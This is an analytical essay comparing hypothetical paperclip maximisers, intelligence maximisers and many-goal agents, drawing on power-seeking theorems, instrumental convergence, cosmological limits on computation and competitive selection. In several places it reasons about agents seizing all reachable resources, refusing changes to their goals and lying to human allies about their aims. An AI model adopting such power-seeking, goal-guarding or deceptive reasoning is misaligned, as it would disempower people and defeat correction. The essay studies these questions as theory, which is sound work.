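Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that people often conflate. The first and weakest is that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue these things. The third and strongest is that those agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Thorstad concludes that recent power-seeking theorems do not adequately support the third claim.

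His first reason is that some of the theorems concern keeping options open or avoiding shutdown rather than gaining power over people. He also argues that they use simple models of learning, which can't capture human thought, to represent agents supposedly clever enough to defeat humanity. He adds that they assume little about what designers would choose, identify some threats that have simple technical fixes, and often concern agents with little moral understanding or motivation.

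Thorstad also points out that agents usually have more than one goal. He would find money very useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people, fairness and the law. This is a good reason to expect an agent with several goals to limit its growth, if it cares about similar things. But it doesn't apply to a paperclip maximiser, which would rob the bank whenever it expected this to increase the total number of paperclips. His objections therefore weaken predictions about the AI systems people will build more than they weaken predictions about paperclip maximisers.

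In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers a superintelligence whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to satisfy it, and that learning how much it wants one outcome gives no information about how much it wants the others. In a single choice between two acts, it is therefore equally likely to prefer either. This holds even if one act brings in more resources, because the agent could care about anything, including how it spends its time. For example, a machine that wants to calculate the digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to gather more matter.

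Gallow does find some biases. Such an agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to preserve its desires in many situations, and to choose acts that allow more choices later. He illustrates the last bias with an agent that can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. If there are five prizes, it should wait unless today's is its favourite, so waiting is best in four cases out of five.

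This resembles the robot at the junction, but Gallow shows that having more choices is different from staying alive. Suppose an agent can choose a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the round, it gets the same choice again. An agent with random desires can be more likely to choose roulette, because many more of the possible plans begin with it. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. He concludes that the biases he does find "at best weakly support" Bostrom's claim that superintelligence would probably lead to existential catastrophe.

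This weakens any argument that starts from complete ignorance of a machine's goals. It has less effect on the comparison between these two agents, because their goals are not chosen at random. A paperclip maximiser is indifferent between mining and calculating if both lead to the same number of paperclips. A many-goal agent may well prefer one to the other, so Gallow's argument is more relevant to it.

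In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the convergence claim. He compares positions by the sets of probabilities an agent could bring about from each. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it. This gives some support to the claim that agents would seek survival, because a living agent could usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened if it had died. It also supports the claim that they would seek information, since an agent can ignore what it learns.

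But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which position such agents will tend to prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule one out, leaving the others a 1/3 chance each, or raise one to a 1/2 chance, leaving the others 1/6 each.

| Agent | Expected utility if it rules one out | Expected utility if it raises one |
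|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | **1** | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | **1/2** |

Both agents want power, but of different kinds. A paperclip maximiser with a linear utility function is hard to please, because nearly every future contains only a tiny fraction as many paperclips as the best one. An intelligence maximiser that uses Legg and Hutter's measure and already scores near the maximum is easy to please, because almost any future in which it keeps its abilities is nearly as good as the best. The paperclip maximiser would therefore take larger risks to grow, while the intelligence maximiser would concentrate on avoiding disaster.

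Tarsney concludes that the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal has some truth, but may be of limited use for predicting what agents will do. He expects it to be more useful for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any expected utility maximiser would find such power attractive, unless its prospects were already very good or it had to give up a great deal to get the power. The drives should therefore better predict the behaviour of an agent that could come to control everything than that of one among many equally powerful agents.

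### The same means but different policies

Two agents that both seek energy can still follow different policies, because each must choose where to get it, what to build with it and what to study.

How much the two agents differ depends partly on how much growth lies ahead. Suppose an agent can settle on a sunny plain, where its industry would grow by 10% a year, or on a mountain full of iron, where it would grow by 9%. The intelligence maximiser has no special use for iron and chooses the plain. For the paperclip maximiser, the iron makes the same amount of industry worth 50% more once it stops growing. If it plans to grow for ten years, it chooses the mountain, because the plain would give it only about 10% more industry. If it plans to grow for a century, the plain would give it about two and a half times as much industry, so it chooses the plain too.

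A long period of growth makes agents more alike wherever one option allows faster growth than the others. Where several options are equally good for growth, an agent's final goal can decide which it chooses. Given a choice between two equally sunny plains, the paperclip maximiser would prefer the one closer to iron, and the intelligence maximiser might prefer the colder one, where it could cool its computers more easily. Their research would overlap in physics and engineering but could diverge in more specialised subjects.

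The many-goal agent may begin to differ from the other two much earlier. A paperclip maximiser loses very little by postponing production, because paperclips made next century are as good as those made today, except that they exist for less time. But a friend may die or a rare species may become extinct while the many-goal agent is building power stations. If it cares about that friend or species in particular, later wealth cannot replace them, so it has reason to use some of its resources to protect them before it finishes growing.

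John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described another difference in 2025. He argued that agents pursue instrumental goals differently from final goals, because pursuing an instrumental goal must not interfere with the rest of the plan. A machine whose final goal was steel wire might melt down its bending machines to make more. A paperclip maximiser also wants wire, but it needs the bending machines to make paperclips.

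The same applies to intelligence. Suppose an agent has 100 tonnes of steel, which it can use for computers or paperclips. At first it wastes most of its steel and gets only 100,000 paperclips from a tonne. Each tonne it puts into computers helps it find savings that add 5,000 to this figure. With T tonnes of computers, it can make

(100 − T) × (100,000 + 5,000T) paperclips

| Steel used for computers | Paperclips from each remaining tonne | Total paperclips |
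|---|---|---|
| 0 tonnes | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 40 tonnes | 300,000 | 18 million |
| 80 tonnes | 500,000 | 10 million |
| 100 tonnes | – | 0 |

The paperclip maximiser does best with 40 tonnes of computers. An intelligence maximiser that becomes more intelligent with every tonne would use all 100. Both want more computers until they have 40 tonnes, so an onlooker who saw only that stage might not notice any difference.

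Terminal and instrumental values also add up differently. According to Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, adding up instrumental values can count the same value more than once. If ore is made into wire and the wire into 100 paperclips, the ore, the wire and the clips may each be worth 100 paperclips to the maximiser at different times, but it ends up with 100 paperclips, not 300. It therefore has no reason to build up a stock of ore, wire or intelligence beyond what it can use.

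In Wentworth's argument, a paperclip maximiser leaves room for its own plan. People matter to that plan only if they are useful or dangerous to it, so the argument doesn't imply that the agent would be restrained towards anyone else. The two agents may also differ little early on, when an intelligence maximiser needs mines, power stations and repair shops too, and has to leave room for them.

### Similar beginnings and different ends

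The robot example can also show how long a resemblance might last. Suppose two robots with independently drawn rewards face the same junction. They turn the same way in 62.5% of cases but choose the same room in only 25%. With 999 rooms on the right and still one on the left, they turn the same way in about 99.8% of cases and choose the same room in 0.1%. Adding rooms on the right makes their first moves more alike and their final choices less alike.

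The two agents' goals may be more closely related than the robots' goals, but the example shows why similar behaviour during growth is weak evidence of similar behaviour later. It does not support Land's view that goals converge on intelligence, because the robots' goals never change.

The drives and theorems therefore give good reason to expect that a paperclip maximiser and most intelligence maximisers, if they are capable planners with much still to gain, would begin by gathering energy, protecting themselves and learning physics. An agent with many goals would probably do the same, but it could have reasons to stop earlier or spare more of what it found. How long the two maximisers would stay alike depends on when they should switch from growth to production.

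## The two agents alone in a finite universe

A paperclip maximiser without rivals can choose freely when to stop growing and start making paperclips. It needs to build enough industry to make many of them, but leave enough time to use that industry. An intelligence maximiser faces the same choice about when to stop building mines and power stations and turn everything into minds. This comparison, like that of the agents during growth, concerns only how they would behave if they existed.

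### When to stop growing

The following model is an invented illustration, not a result from the literature. An agent owns capital K, which includes all its machines and power stations. K grows at the continuous rate g when the agent reinvests; otherwise K stays the same and each unit of capital makes p paperclips a year. The agent wants to make as many paperclips as possible by time T.

Suppose it is now time t. If the agent makes paperclips for a short period dt, it gets pK dt of them. If it reinvests for that period, it gets gK dt of extra capital, and each extra unit can make p(T − t) paperclips in the time left. Reinvesting is therefore better as long as

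g × (T − t) > 1

and the agent should switch to production at time T − 1/g. If g is 1 a year and T is 100 years, it makes no paperclips at all for 99 years and then makes all of them in the last year. The size of the original workshop and the speed of its bending machines make no difference to the date.

| Year of the switch | Paperclips, as a share of the best possible total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁴¹ |
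| 90 | 0.001 |
| 98 | 0.74 |
| 99 | 1 |
| 99.5 | 0.82 |

Such a long wait makes sense only if capital can keep growing. After 99 years at this rate, it would be e⁹⁹, or about 10⁴³, times its original size. A one-tonne workshop would grow to about 10⁴⁶ kilograms. That is more than the mass of all the stars in a large supercluster of galaxies, which *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) puts at about 3 × 10⁴⁵ kilograms.

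Suppose instead that capital can't exceed a million times its original size. The agent reaches this limit in about 14 years. Reinvestment then gains nothing, so it makes paperclips for the remaining 86 years. An intelligence maximiser would reach the limit at the same time and start making computers. The two agents' behaviour therefore diverges in year 14 instead of year 99.

Growth would probably slow down gradually instead of stopping at a fixed limit. By the same reasoning, the agent should switch when its growth rate has fallen to 1 divided by the time left. That threshold is 2% a year with 50 years left, and a billionth a year with a billion years left. If the agent's capital filled a sphere that expanded at a constant speed, capital would grow as t³ and the growth rate would be 3/t, so the agent should switch three-quarters of the way through the time available.

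An agent spreading through space wouldn't have to stop growing everywhere at once, though. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković expect the investment in each newly settled solar system to be small and brief. Once a system has sent out its probes, it may add little more to growth, so the agent could make paperclips there while the probes settled other systems.

If the agent had unlimited time and room to grow, the model would set no time for the switch. The agent would be like one that can always get a larger prize by waiting one more step, and so never collects any. This problem does not arise in a finite universe.

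### How much intelligence is worth buying

The paperclip maximiser with 100 tonnes of steel did best by using 40 tonnes for computers. In general, it should put more resources into intelligence only while each extra kilogram or joule leads to more paperclips than it would in direct production.

How much matter a paperclip maximiser should spend on research depends on how much it controls, because a discovery is worth more when it applies to more material. Suppose the agent could waste less metal if it first built a computer with the mass of the Earth, about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms. An agent that controlled only the Earth would have no material left for paperclips. An agent that controlled 10⁵⁰ kilograms would make more paperclips overall if the discovery increased its yield by more than six parts in 10²⁶. A paperclip maximiser with great resources might therefore become extremely intelligent before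 it made its first paperclip.

But the yield can't rise above 100%. If the agent already turned all but one part in 10³⁰ of its matter into paperclips, no further improvement in yield could make up for the paperclips lost by building that computer. Once its computers had made the last discovery worth making, the agent could also melt them down for paperclips. It would then have lost only the energy the computers had used and some time. An intelligence maximiser might melt down old computers too, but only to build better ones.

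### Three ways of counting paperclips

The model counts paperclips ever made, as Bostrom's 2003 wording suggests. An agent that counted the paperclips in existence at time T would behave differently, because its machines contain steel that could be made into paperclips. It would keep growing until it had just enough time left to turn nearly everything it owned into paperclips.

Yudkowsky's formula multiplies paperclips by the time they last. A paperclip that the agent makes at time t then counts for T − t years. If the agent switches at time s, its total is

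p × K(s) × (T − s)² / 2

which is largest when s is T − 2/g. In the example, the agent switches in year 98 instead of year 99, because paperclips that exist for longer are worth more.

The three goals lead to very different behaviour over longer periods, even though the difference of a year seems small. An agent that counts paperclips ever made can melt them down and reuse the metal, so it never runs out of material. An agent that counts paperclip-years has to preserve its paperclips. An agent that counts the paperclips at the end needs its builders to specify an end time, because the universe may never end.

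Paperclips also don't last forever. The physicist Freeman Dyson calculated in *Time Without End* (1979) that even the most rigid solids lose their shape in about 10⁶⁵ years, because their atoms slip past each other by quantum tunnelling. He assumed that protons never decay. If they do, matter might last only 10³⁴ years or somewhat longer.

On these figures, an agent that counts paperclip-years has an overwhelming reason to put growth first. Suppose it could eventually make 2 × 10⁵³ paperclips of one gram each, with a total mass roughly equal to that of the stars it could reach at nearly the speed of light. If each paperclip lasts 10⁶⁵ years, delaying the whole project by a trillion years loses as many paperclip-years as making two fewer paperclips. The agent would accept the delay if it could then make three more. If paperclips last only 10³⁴ years, the delay loses one part in 10²² of the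 total, which even a very slightly larger supply of matter would outweigh.

### How much matter it could reach

The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so nothing that leaves the Earth today can ever reach some of the galaxies we can see. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), the boundary is at a redshift of about 1.8, meaning that light arriving from there has stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, out of roughly 6 × 10²² in the observable universe.

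Spacecraft are slower than radio signals and would reach less. The table shows estimates by Sandberg and his co-authors, in kilograms.

| Reach | Stars | All mass, including gas and dark matter |
|---|---|---|
| One large supercluster | 2.7 × 10⁴⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Travel at 50% of the speed of light | 5.2 × 10⁴⁸ | 6.3 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Travel at 80% | 3.5 × 10⁴⁹ | 4.2 × 10⁵¹ |
| Travel at 99% | 1.9 × 10⁵⁰ | 2.3 × 10⁵² |

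An agent that expanded at 99% of the speed of light instead of 50% could reach about 36 times as much mass. Both maximisers therefore have good reason to study propulsion. They also have good reason to launch early, even if they intend to produce late, because galaxies keep moving out of reach.

They might disagree about what to do when they arrived. Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, argues that an advanced civilisation would surround distant stars with energy collectors and use the energy to push the stars home. Otherwise, over the next 100 billion years or so, it would lose access to every star outside the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes ours. He thinks gathering stars could increase its energy supply several thousandfold.

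However, transporting matter takes a lot of fuel. In one calculation by Sandberg and colleagues, colonists who travelled outwards at the speed of light could send home about 2,700 times the mass of the home supercluster, but this would be only 7.7% of the mass within reach. They would use the rest as fuel. A paperclip maximiser could avoid this loss by making its paperclips where it finds the matter, because a paperclip counts equally wherever it is.

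An intelligence maximiser that wants a single mind to be as intelligent as possible has much more reason to make that sacrifice, since the parts of a mind have to communicate. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) calculates that if a civilisation expands at about 26% of the speed of light, half of its final volume consists of colonies that can never send a signal home after they are established. By the same formula, the share is about 87% at 99% of the speed of light. Those colonies would be worthless to an agent that wanted one great mind, but not to one that added up the intelligence of all minds.

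The isolated colonies would have to preserve their goal without help, whatever it was. For example, if the makers had left it unclear whether microscopic paperclips count, two colonies could decide differently and never learn that they disagreed.

### Matter and free energy

Free energy is energy that can still do work. A hot block and a cold block can drive an engine between them until they reach the same temperature. All the energy is still there at that point, but none of it is free, and the entropy of the two blocks has risen to its maximum.

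Making paperclips mainly uses up matter, while computation mainly uses up free energy. The agent needs energy to shape the wire, but a finished paperclip needs no more. A chip can do one calculation after another, as long as something powers it and carries away the heat.

Physics sets a minimum price for part of this work. According to Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit of information at temperature T must give off at least

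E = kT ln 2

as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T now stands for temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, 300 K, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 2.7 K, the present temperature of the faint radiation that fills all of space, it is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. A computer can avoid the cost for many calculations by keeping a record of every step, so that it could run them backwards. But it has to erase bits when it corrects errors or clears its memory for something new.

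The two agents would therefore value the same objects differently. Dark matter makes up about 85% of the mass in the table. Sandberg and colleagues think that it might supply energy but couldn't hold a structure, so it may be able to power a computer but couldn't be made into paperclips. Similarly, an advanced agent might still extract energy from a star that had collapsed into a black hole, but could no longer make it into anything.

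Another case is galaxy collisions, which fling gas and stars into empty space. An agent could in principle prevent one by pushing a galaxy aside. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that this would take at least 3.5% of the galaxy's total mass. More than 95% of a galaxy is dark matter, so an agent that could burn only ordinary matter would use up nearly all the ordinary matter in the galaxy. An agent that wanted raw material would let the galaxies collide, while one that could run on dark matter might find the push worthwhile.

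The contrast isn't absolute, because computers need matter too. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that the atoms in a supercluster could store roughly 10⁶⁹ bits, so an intelligence maximiser that wanted more memory could also run out of matter. And a paperclip maximiser needs free energy to move and shape its material. Making steel paperclips would help supply this energy, because most of the matter in stars is hydrogen and helium, and fusing these into iron releases energy.

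### Thinking forever on a finite supply

If free energy limits thought, an intelligence maximiser has to make its supply last. Dyson proposed a way to make a finite supply last forever. He assumed that a creature could think at any temperature, but more slowly in the cold. If it halves its temperature, it thinks half as fast and uses a quarter of the power, so each thought takes half as much energy.

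Cooling alone isn't enough, because a very cold creature can't radiate its waste heat as fast as it produces it. Dyson therefore added hibernation, during which the creature stops thinking but its radiator continues to give off heat. In his example, the temperature and the fraction of time that the creature is awake both fall as t^(−3/8). Its rate of thinking then falls as t^(−3/4), and its total amount of thought grows without limit as t^(1/4), doubling each time the universe becomes 16 times older. The power it uses falls as t^(−9/8), fast enough that it uses only a finite amount of energy over all time. A society as complex as present humanity could last forever on about as much energy as the sun radiates in a few hours.

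Dyson wrote before astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is speeding up. In an accelerating universe, space never cools below about 10⁻³⁰ K. Krauss and Starkman point out in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that the creature then can't keep reducing the energy each thought uses, so a finite supply of energy is enough for only a finite number of thoughts.

Krauss and Starkman argue that the plan would fail even in a universe that expanded more gently. The sleeping creature needs an alarm clock to wake it, and any alarm clock uses energy and eventually breaks. The creature can also collect only a finite amount of matter, so its memory is finite. A computer that never erased anything might run forever, but it could do only a finite number of different calculations. They call this "eternal reshuffling of the same data" and don't count it as life.

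According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson later replied that his main argument works for analogue computers, which store information in continuous quantities, but accepted that it fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. *Universal Limits on Computation* argues that an accelerating universe limits the total information any civilisation can ever store and process. But nobody knows what causes the acceleration, and *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) describes a confusing number of incompatible models of where it leads.

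The ceiling matters a great deal for an intelligence maximiser because it forces the agent to stop growing even if it manages everything perfectly. A paperclip maximiser would be limited by the amount of matter even without this ceiling.

### Whether to wait for the cold

Landauer's formula suggests that a computer could do far more with its energy if it waited for the universe to cool. The universe will cool from 2.7 K to its minimum temperature in about 1.4 trillion years, and erasing a bit would then give off about 10³⁰ times less heat. Sandberg and colleagues concluded that a civilisation that wanted as much computation as possible should expand, secure its territory and then sleep until the universe is cold. They called this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot season, and offered it as a reason why we don't see aliens. By their figures, the energy in the Earth's mass could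 power more computation at that temperature than the whole observable universe could today.

They also explain that the sleeper would eventually wake up because the minimum temperature stops energy from becoming more valuable forever. Otherwise, the agent would always do better by waiting longer, which they call the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". The agent might start much earlier, in about 270 billion years, because below 10⁻⁸ K further cooling no longer reduces its errors. Once awake, it should work slowly, since its own waste heat warms it up. If it used power 10,000 times more slowly, it could erase about ten times as many bits in total.

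If this were right, the two agents would behave very differently once they had finished growing. The paperclip maximiser would start making paperclips, while the intelligence maximiser would stay dormant for hundreds of billions of years. Sandberg and colleagues note that their argument wouldn't apply to an agent that could turn energy into something valuable without computation.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that there is no reason to sleep. Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that a computer must shed its entropy by heating the background radiation. But the universe is now full of objects at different temperatures, and these can absorb entropy too. Suppose a hot block and a cold block together have 1,000 bits less entropy than they would have at a shared temperature. An ideal engine running between them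 can erase 1,000 bits, whether today or in a trillion years, because the number doesn't depend on the background temperature.

Waiting starts to pay only after the agent has taken control of all accessible matter and brought all of it to a single temperature. The background is then the only colder thing left. If the agent's matter is at temperature T_R, the background is at T, and C is the matter's capacity to hold heat, the agent can erase

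N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

more bits. If it waits until the background has fallen from half of T_R to a hundredth of T_R, N becomes about 300 times larger. An agent that instead used each small difference in temperature as soon as it appeared would gain almost nothing after its first round. Even at this stage, it could avoid waiting by trapping some of the background radiation in insulated boxes and using it as a new cold store, as long as it could still find matter for the walls.

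This reply is convincing because Bennett and colleagues derive the original result from its hidden assumption and show that the assumption is false for the present universe. They admit that their model leaves out much of cosmology, so they don't know whether waiting would still be worthwhile at the very end.

They add that the same reasoning applies to a civilisation that wants to arrange matter in particular ways, such as into works of art the size of galaxies, with friction taking the place of computing errors. It therefore also applies to a paperclip maximiser. Both maximisers have reason to take control of everything they can reach, including cold and apparently useless matter, and neither has reason to sleep first. The temperature of the universe gives much less reason to expect them to differ than the aestivation hypothesis suggests.

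### What each agent would leave behind

Once growth has ended, the result depends on what each agent wants and on how it counts.

| Agent | What it counts | Likely end state |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser | Paperclips ever made | Machines that remake the same wire until the free energy runs out |
| Paperclip maximiser | Paperclips on a set date | Almost nothing but paperclips on that date |
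| Paperclip maximiser | Paperclip-years | Cold stores of paperclips with a few guards |
| Intelligence maximiser | Total computation | Computers that run slowly until the free energy runs out |
| Intelligence maximiser | Highest intelligence ever reached | One enormous mind, which need not last |
| Intelligence maximiser | Intelligence multiplied by years | Minds in good repair that save their energy |
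| Many-goal agent | Knowledge, company and variety | Groups of different minds in touch with one another |

The two maximisers would build different things in every case, and a universe of paperclips would be easy to tell from a universe of computers unless the paperclip maximiser also counted simulated paperclips. But their patterns of behaviour may depend more on the counting rule than on whether they count paperclips or intelligence. A paperclip maximiser that keeps remaking the same wire and an intelligence maximiser that wants computation would both ration their free energy. A paperclip maximiser that counts clips on a set date and an intelligence maximiser that aims for a record level of intelligence would both sacrifice everything to a single moment. If the agents multiplied what they count by the years it lasted, they would both maintain what they had built.

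The paperclip maximiser still needs some intelligence to protect its paperclips. A one-tonne guard uses material that could make a million paperclips, so the agent would keep it if it saved more than a million from dust, collisions or slow decay, adjusting for how long they would have lasted. The agent would choose the guard that needs the fewest resources to do the job. After that, the most intelligent thing in the universe might be much less intelligent than the agent was while it was growing.

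The many-goal agent would still find it harder to postpone what it wants. If it wants knowledge of distant galaxies, it has to look early. Krauss and Starkman calculate that in a little over two trillion years, the expansion will have stretched even the most energetic light from outside our supercluster too far to be detected. If it wants company, it has to keep its friends close, because a message takes 326 million years to cross a supercluster. It might also leave some stars burning because it likes to look at them, which either maximiser would consider a waste.

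Variety, or at least the memory of it, eventually runs out too. Dyson thought immortality hardly worthwhile if one had to forget one's origins to make room for new experiences. He suggested recording information in quantities such as the angle between two stars, which one could measure more precisely as the universe expanded, but this memory would grow only with the logarithm of time. A many-goal agent might reasonably prefer a shorter, richer future to an extremely long one.

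### After the last improvement

A paperclip maximiser that can make no more paperclips may still have paperclips to protect. It is less obvious what an intelligence maximiser would want once it could grow no further.

If an intelligence maximiser wants the highest possible intelligence for as long as possible, it would maintain itself. It can keep the ability to solve problems without solving any, and thinking uses energy that it could save for repairs. It would therefore spend its time on upkeep and work only on problems whose solutions might help it last longer.

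If the intelligence maximiser wants as much computation as possible, it would keep running whichever calculation used the least energy. That calculation could easily be the endless reshuffling that Krauss and Starkman did not count as life.

If an agent wants to *become* more intelligent, and its goal counts each improvement but ignores losses, it could learn everything it can, erase its memory and learn it all again. An agent that counts paperclips ever made could likewise melt down and remake the same paperclip. Each round would use up some free energy. Erasing a memory of 10¹⁶ bits at 2.7 K would release at least 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ joules of heat, in addition to the energy used for learning. If the goal subtracted losses, the agent would gain nothing from starting again, and would have nothing left to do once it had learned everything it could.

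Only a many-goal agent would go on making discoveries or enjoying company after it had finished growing.

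## The two agents as rivals

A paperclip maximiser that has the universe to itself can waste a century and still make nearly all the paperclips it could have made. If an intelligence maximiser is growing nearby, the same delay might leave it able to make almost none. Some people who accept that a paperclip maximiser could exist therefore expect it to lose to an intelligence maximiser.

### The selection argument

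*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay that draws heavily on Land, defends this view. It grants that a genius paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it. Its argument concerns agents that emerge from a process such as training, improve themselves and compete with one another. It argues that such agents have a systematic advantage if they aim at intelligence, at keeping their options open and at understanding the world. If so, paperclip maximisers could exist but would be unlikely to last.

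The author contrasts intelligence with a claw, which helps an animal in only one way of life. Intelligence helps in nearly all of them and can also improve the mechanisms of adaptation themselves. An agent that fills a region with identical paperclips has stopped improving, so better agents will overrun it. The usual reply is that a paperclip maximiser can do science and hoard computers for the sake of paperclips. The author accepts this, but says it doesn't settle which agent's motives will best survive reflection, new theories and surprises.

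The essay's evidence from human history is weaker. The essay says that an urge to explore the next valley grew into a wish to map the radiation left over from the early universe, and that a wish for status led to rockets, abstract mathematics and people who ruin their lives over chess. But a person who ruins their life over chess has used general intelligence to serve a very narrow goal. The other examples show human goals spreading in many directions, not converging on intelligence.

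### What a narrow goal costs

The author lists five things a very capable agent must do to keep a goal like making paperclips. The right-hand column adds the matching task for an intelligence maximiser.

| Paperclip maximiser | Intelligence maximiser |
|---|---|
| Learn enough physics, biology, economics and strategy to win | Learn the same things |
| Keep the idea of a paperclip clear as its theories change | Keep its definition of intelligence clear |
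| Go on wanting paperclips after learning that the goal arose by accident | Go on wanting intelligence, whose origin may be just as accidental |
| Refuse changes that would make its motives more adaptive | Refuse changes that would make it want something else |
| Defend its territory against agents that pursue general ability directly | Defend its territory against everyone |

The author calls the burden of these tasks an "alignment tax", but an intelligence maximiser would bear most of it too. The author expects the second task to burden Clippy most, because "paperclip" is a crude human concept that the agent must keep translating into physics. An intelligence maximiser has the same problem, and its goal is harder to define. The third task may take no effort. People who learn that natural selection gave them their love for their children can go on loving them without effort.

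A rival that had no fixed goal and simply became whatever wins would have an advantage over Clippy, because it could accept changes that both maximisers would have to refuse. But it wouldn't be an intelligence maximiser, since it would give up intelligence whenever being less intelligent helped it win.

The author also names five observations that would count against the argument:

- Increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets through major changes in their picture of the world.
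- Systems that modify themselves protect whatever goals they inherited, without drifting towards a general wish for more options.
- Agents with rigid, narrow targets routinely beat agents that optimise for intelligence in complex environments.
- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals, in people or in AIs.
- A single agent locks in a thin goal before any selection can act.

The third is too strict. Selection requires one kind of agent to win more often than the other, so the argument would fail if the narrow agents only matched their rivals. A fair contest would also be hard to run, because the agents would have to start out equally able. One reader who thought the essay sounded right still had trouble making its claim concrete enough to bet on.

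### Copying the rival's strategy

In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if playing second. The extra mark never hurts, so both players would win, which is impossible. Game theorists call this a strategy-stealing argument.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) applied a similar idea to AI. He assumed that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning wealth and power they can later use for whatever they want. He meant it as an assumption to use in arguments and to test for failures, not as a theorem.

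In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (Carlsmith, 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the idea with a paperclip maximiser competing against a utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible. The two act the same way until the end, when one builds paperclips and the other builds whatever contains the most wellbeing. The same reasoning applies to an intelligence maximiser. If it gains territory by studying abstract mathematics, the paperclip maximiser can do the same. Competition would therefore make these two agents behave alike for longer than they would alone, because neither can safely start producing what it values while growth still determines how resources are divided.

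Christiano accepted that anyone who cares less about the long term will have less influence over it, but regarded this as a one-time loss. Wei Dai answered in the comments that a one-time loss could still remove much of the universe's potential value. Such a loss is more of a problem for the many-goal agent than for either maximiser. If that agent spends a fifth of its wealth on protecting its friends and then grows as fast as everyone else, it will always have about a fifth less than it could have had.

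Wei Dai also doubted that humans could understand an AI's subtler strategies well enough to copy them. Clippy is as intelligent as its rival, so it would have less trouble, although it couldn't copy a strategy that its rival kept secret.

Carlsmith lists further exceptions. An agent may refuse to lie or steal, object to the suffering that a winning strategy causes, or have something fragile to protect, such as human bodies. Clippy has no scruples, and it need not own any paperclips until the race is over. It could have trouble with persuasion, since a machine that promises more intelligence will probably attract more human allies than one that promises paperclips. Clippy would have to lie about its goal or offer them something else. Carlsmith also mentions agents that don't care what their successors value, and so don't have to spend resources on preventing their goals from drifting. Clippy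 and an intelligence maximiser would both have to do this.

### A small handicap in a long race

Even a small cost could be decisive if it accumulated for long enough. As an illustration with invented growth rates, suppose each agent starts with one kilogram of machinery and there are 10⁵³ kilograms to compete for, somewhat more than they could probably reach. To grow that much, an agent must multiply its size by e, about 2.72, roughly 122 times, because ln 10⁵³ ≈ 122. If one agent's growth rate is lower by a fraction h, then at the moment its rival finishes,

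slower agent's size ÷ rival's size = e^(−122h)

| Handicap in growth rate | Size relative to the rival |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.3 |
| 5% | 0.002 |
| 10% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

In Christiano's race between two projects whose productivity varied randomly, a 5% handicap hardly changed the odds. Between these two agents, the same handicap compounds, leaving the slower one with about 0.2% as much as its rival. The slower agent could make up for a 1% handicap by starting with 3.4 kilograms instead of one, but to make up for a 10% handicap, it would have to start with about 200 tonnes.

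The formula applies only when an agent loses the same fraction of its growth at every size, and most of the tasks in the essay's list seem to need a fixed amount of resources instead. Working out what counts as a paperclip under a new theory might take a very large computer, but the agent can do it once and send the answer to all its factories. A one-tonne computer would be half the mass of a two-tonne agent but a negligible part of one the size of the Moon. Christiano suggests that some learning methods waste a constant fraction of their resources when aimed at outside objects, which would be more serious because the loss would compound. The selection argument relies on a proportional loss of this kind, and the essay doesn't estimate its size.

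If an intelligence maximiser builds more computers than growth requires, because it likes being intelligent, it also falls behind by the same formula. To keep up, it has to postpone part of what it wants, as Clippy does.

The universe also limits how long a loss can compound. Exponential growth is plausible while an agent is taking apart the planets around one star, but after that the speed of light limits its expansion. If exponential growth stopped at 10²⁷ kilograms, about half the mass of Jupiter, the agent would have multiplied its mass by e only 62 times. A 1% handicap would then leave the slower agent 54% as large as its rival, and a 10% handicap about 0.2% as large. From then on, the outcome depends on how fast each agent's spacecraft travel.

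### Carrying a goal through space

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, considered this stage of the race in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (Shulman, 2012). He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to colonise an empty universe at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as quickly as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would do almost exactly as well as the Locusts, because they could travel at nearly full speed to the most distant accessible galaxies before turning to making people happy.

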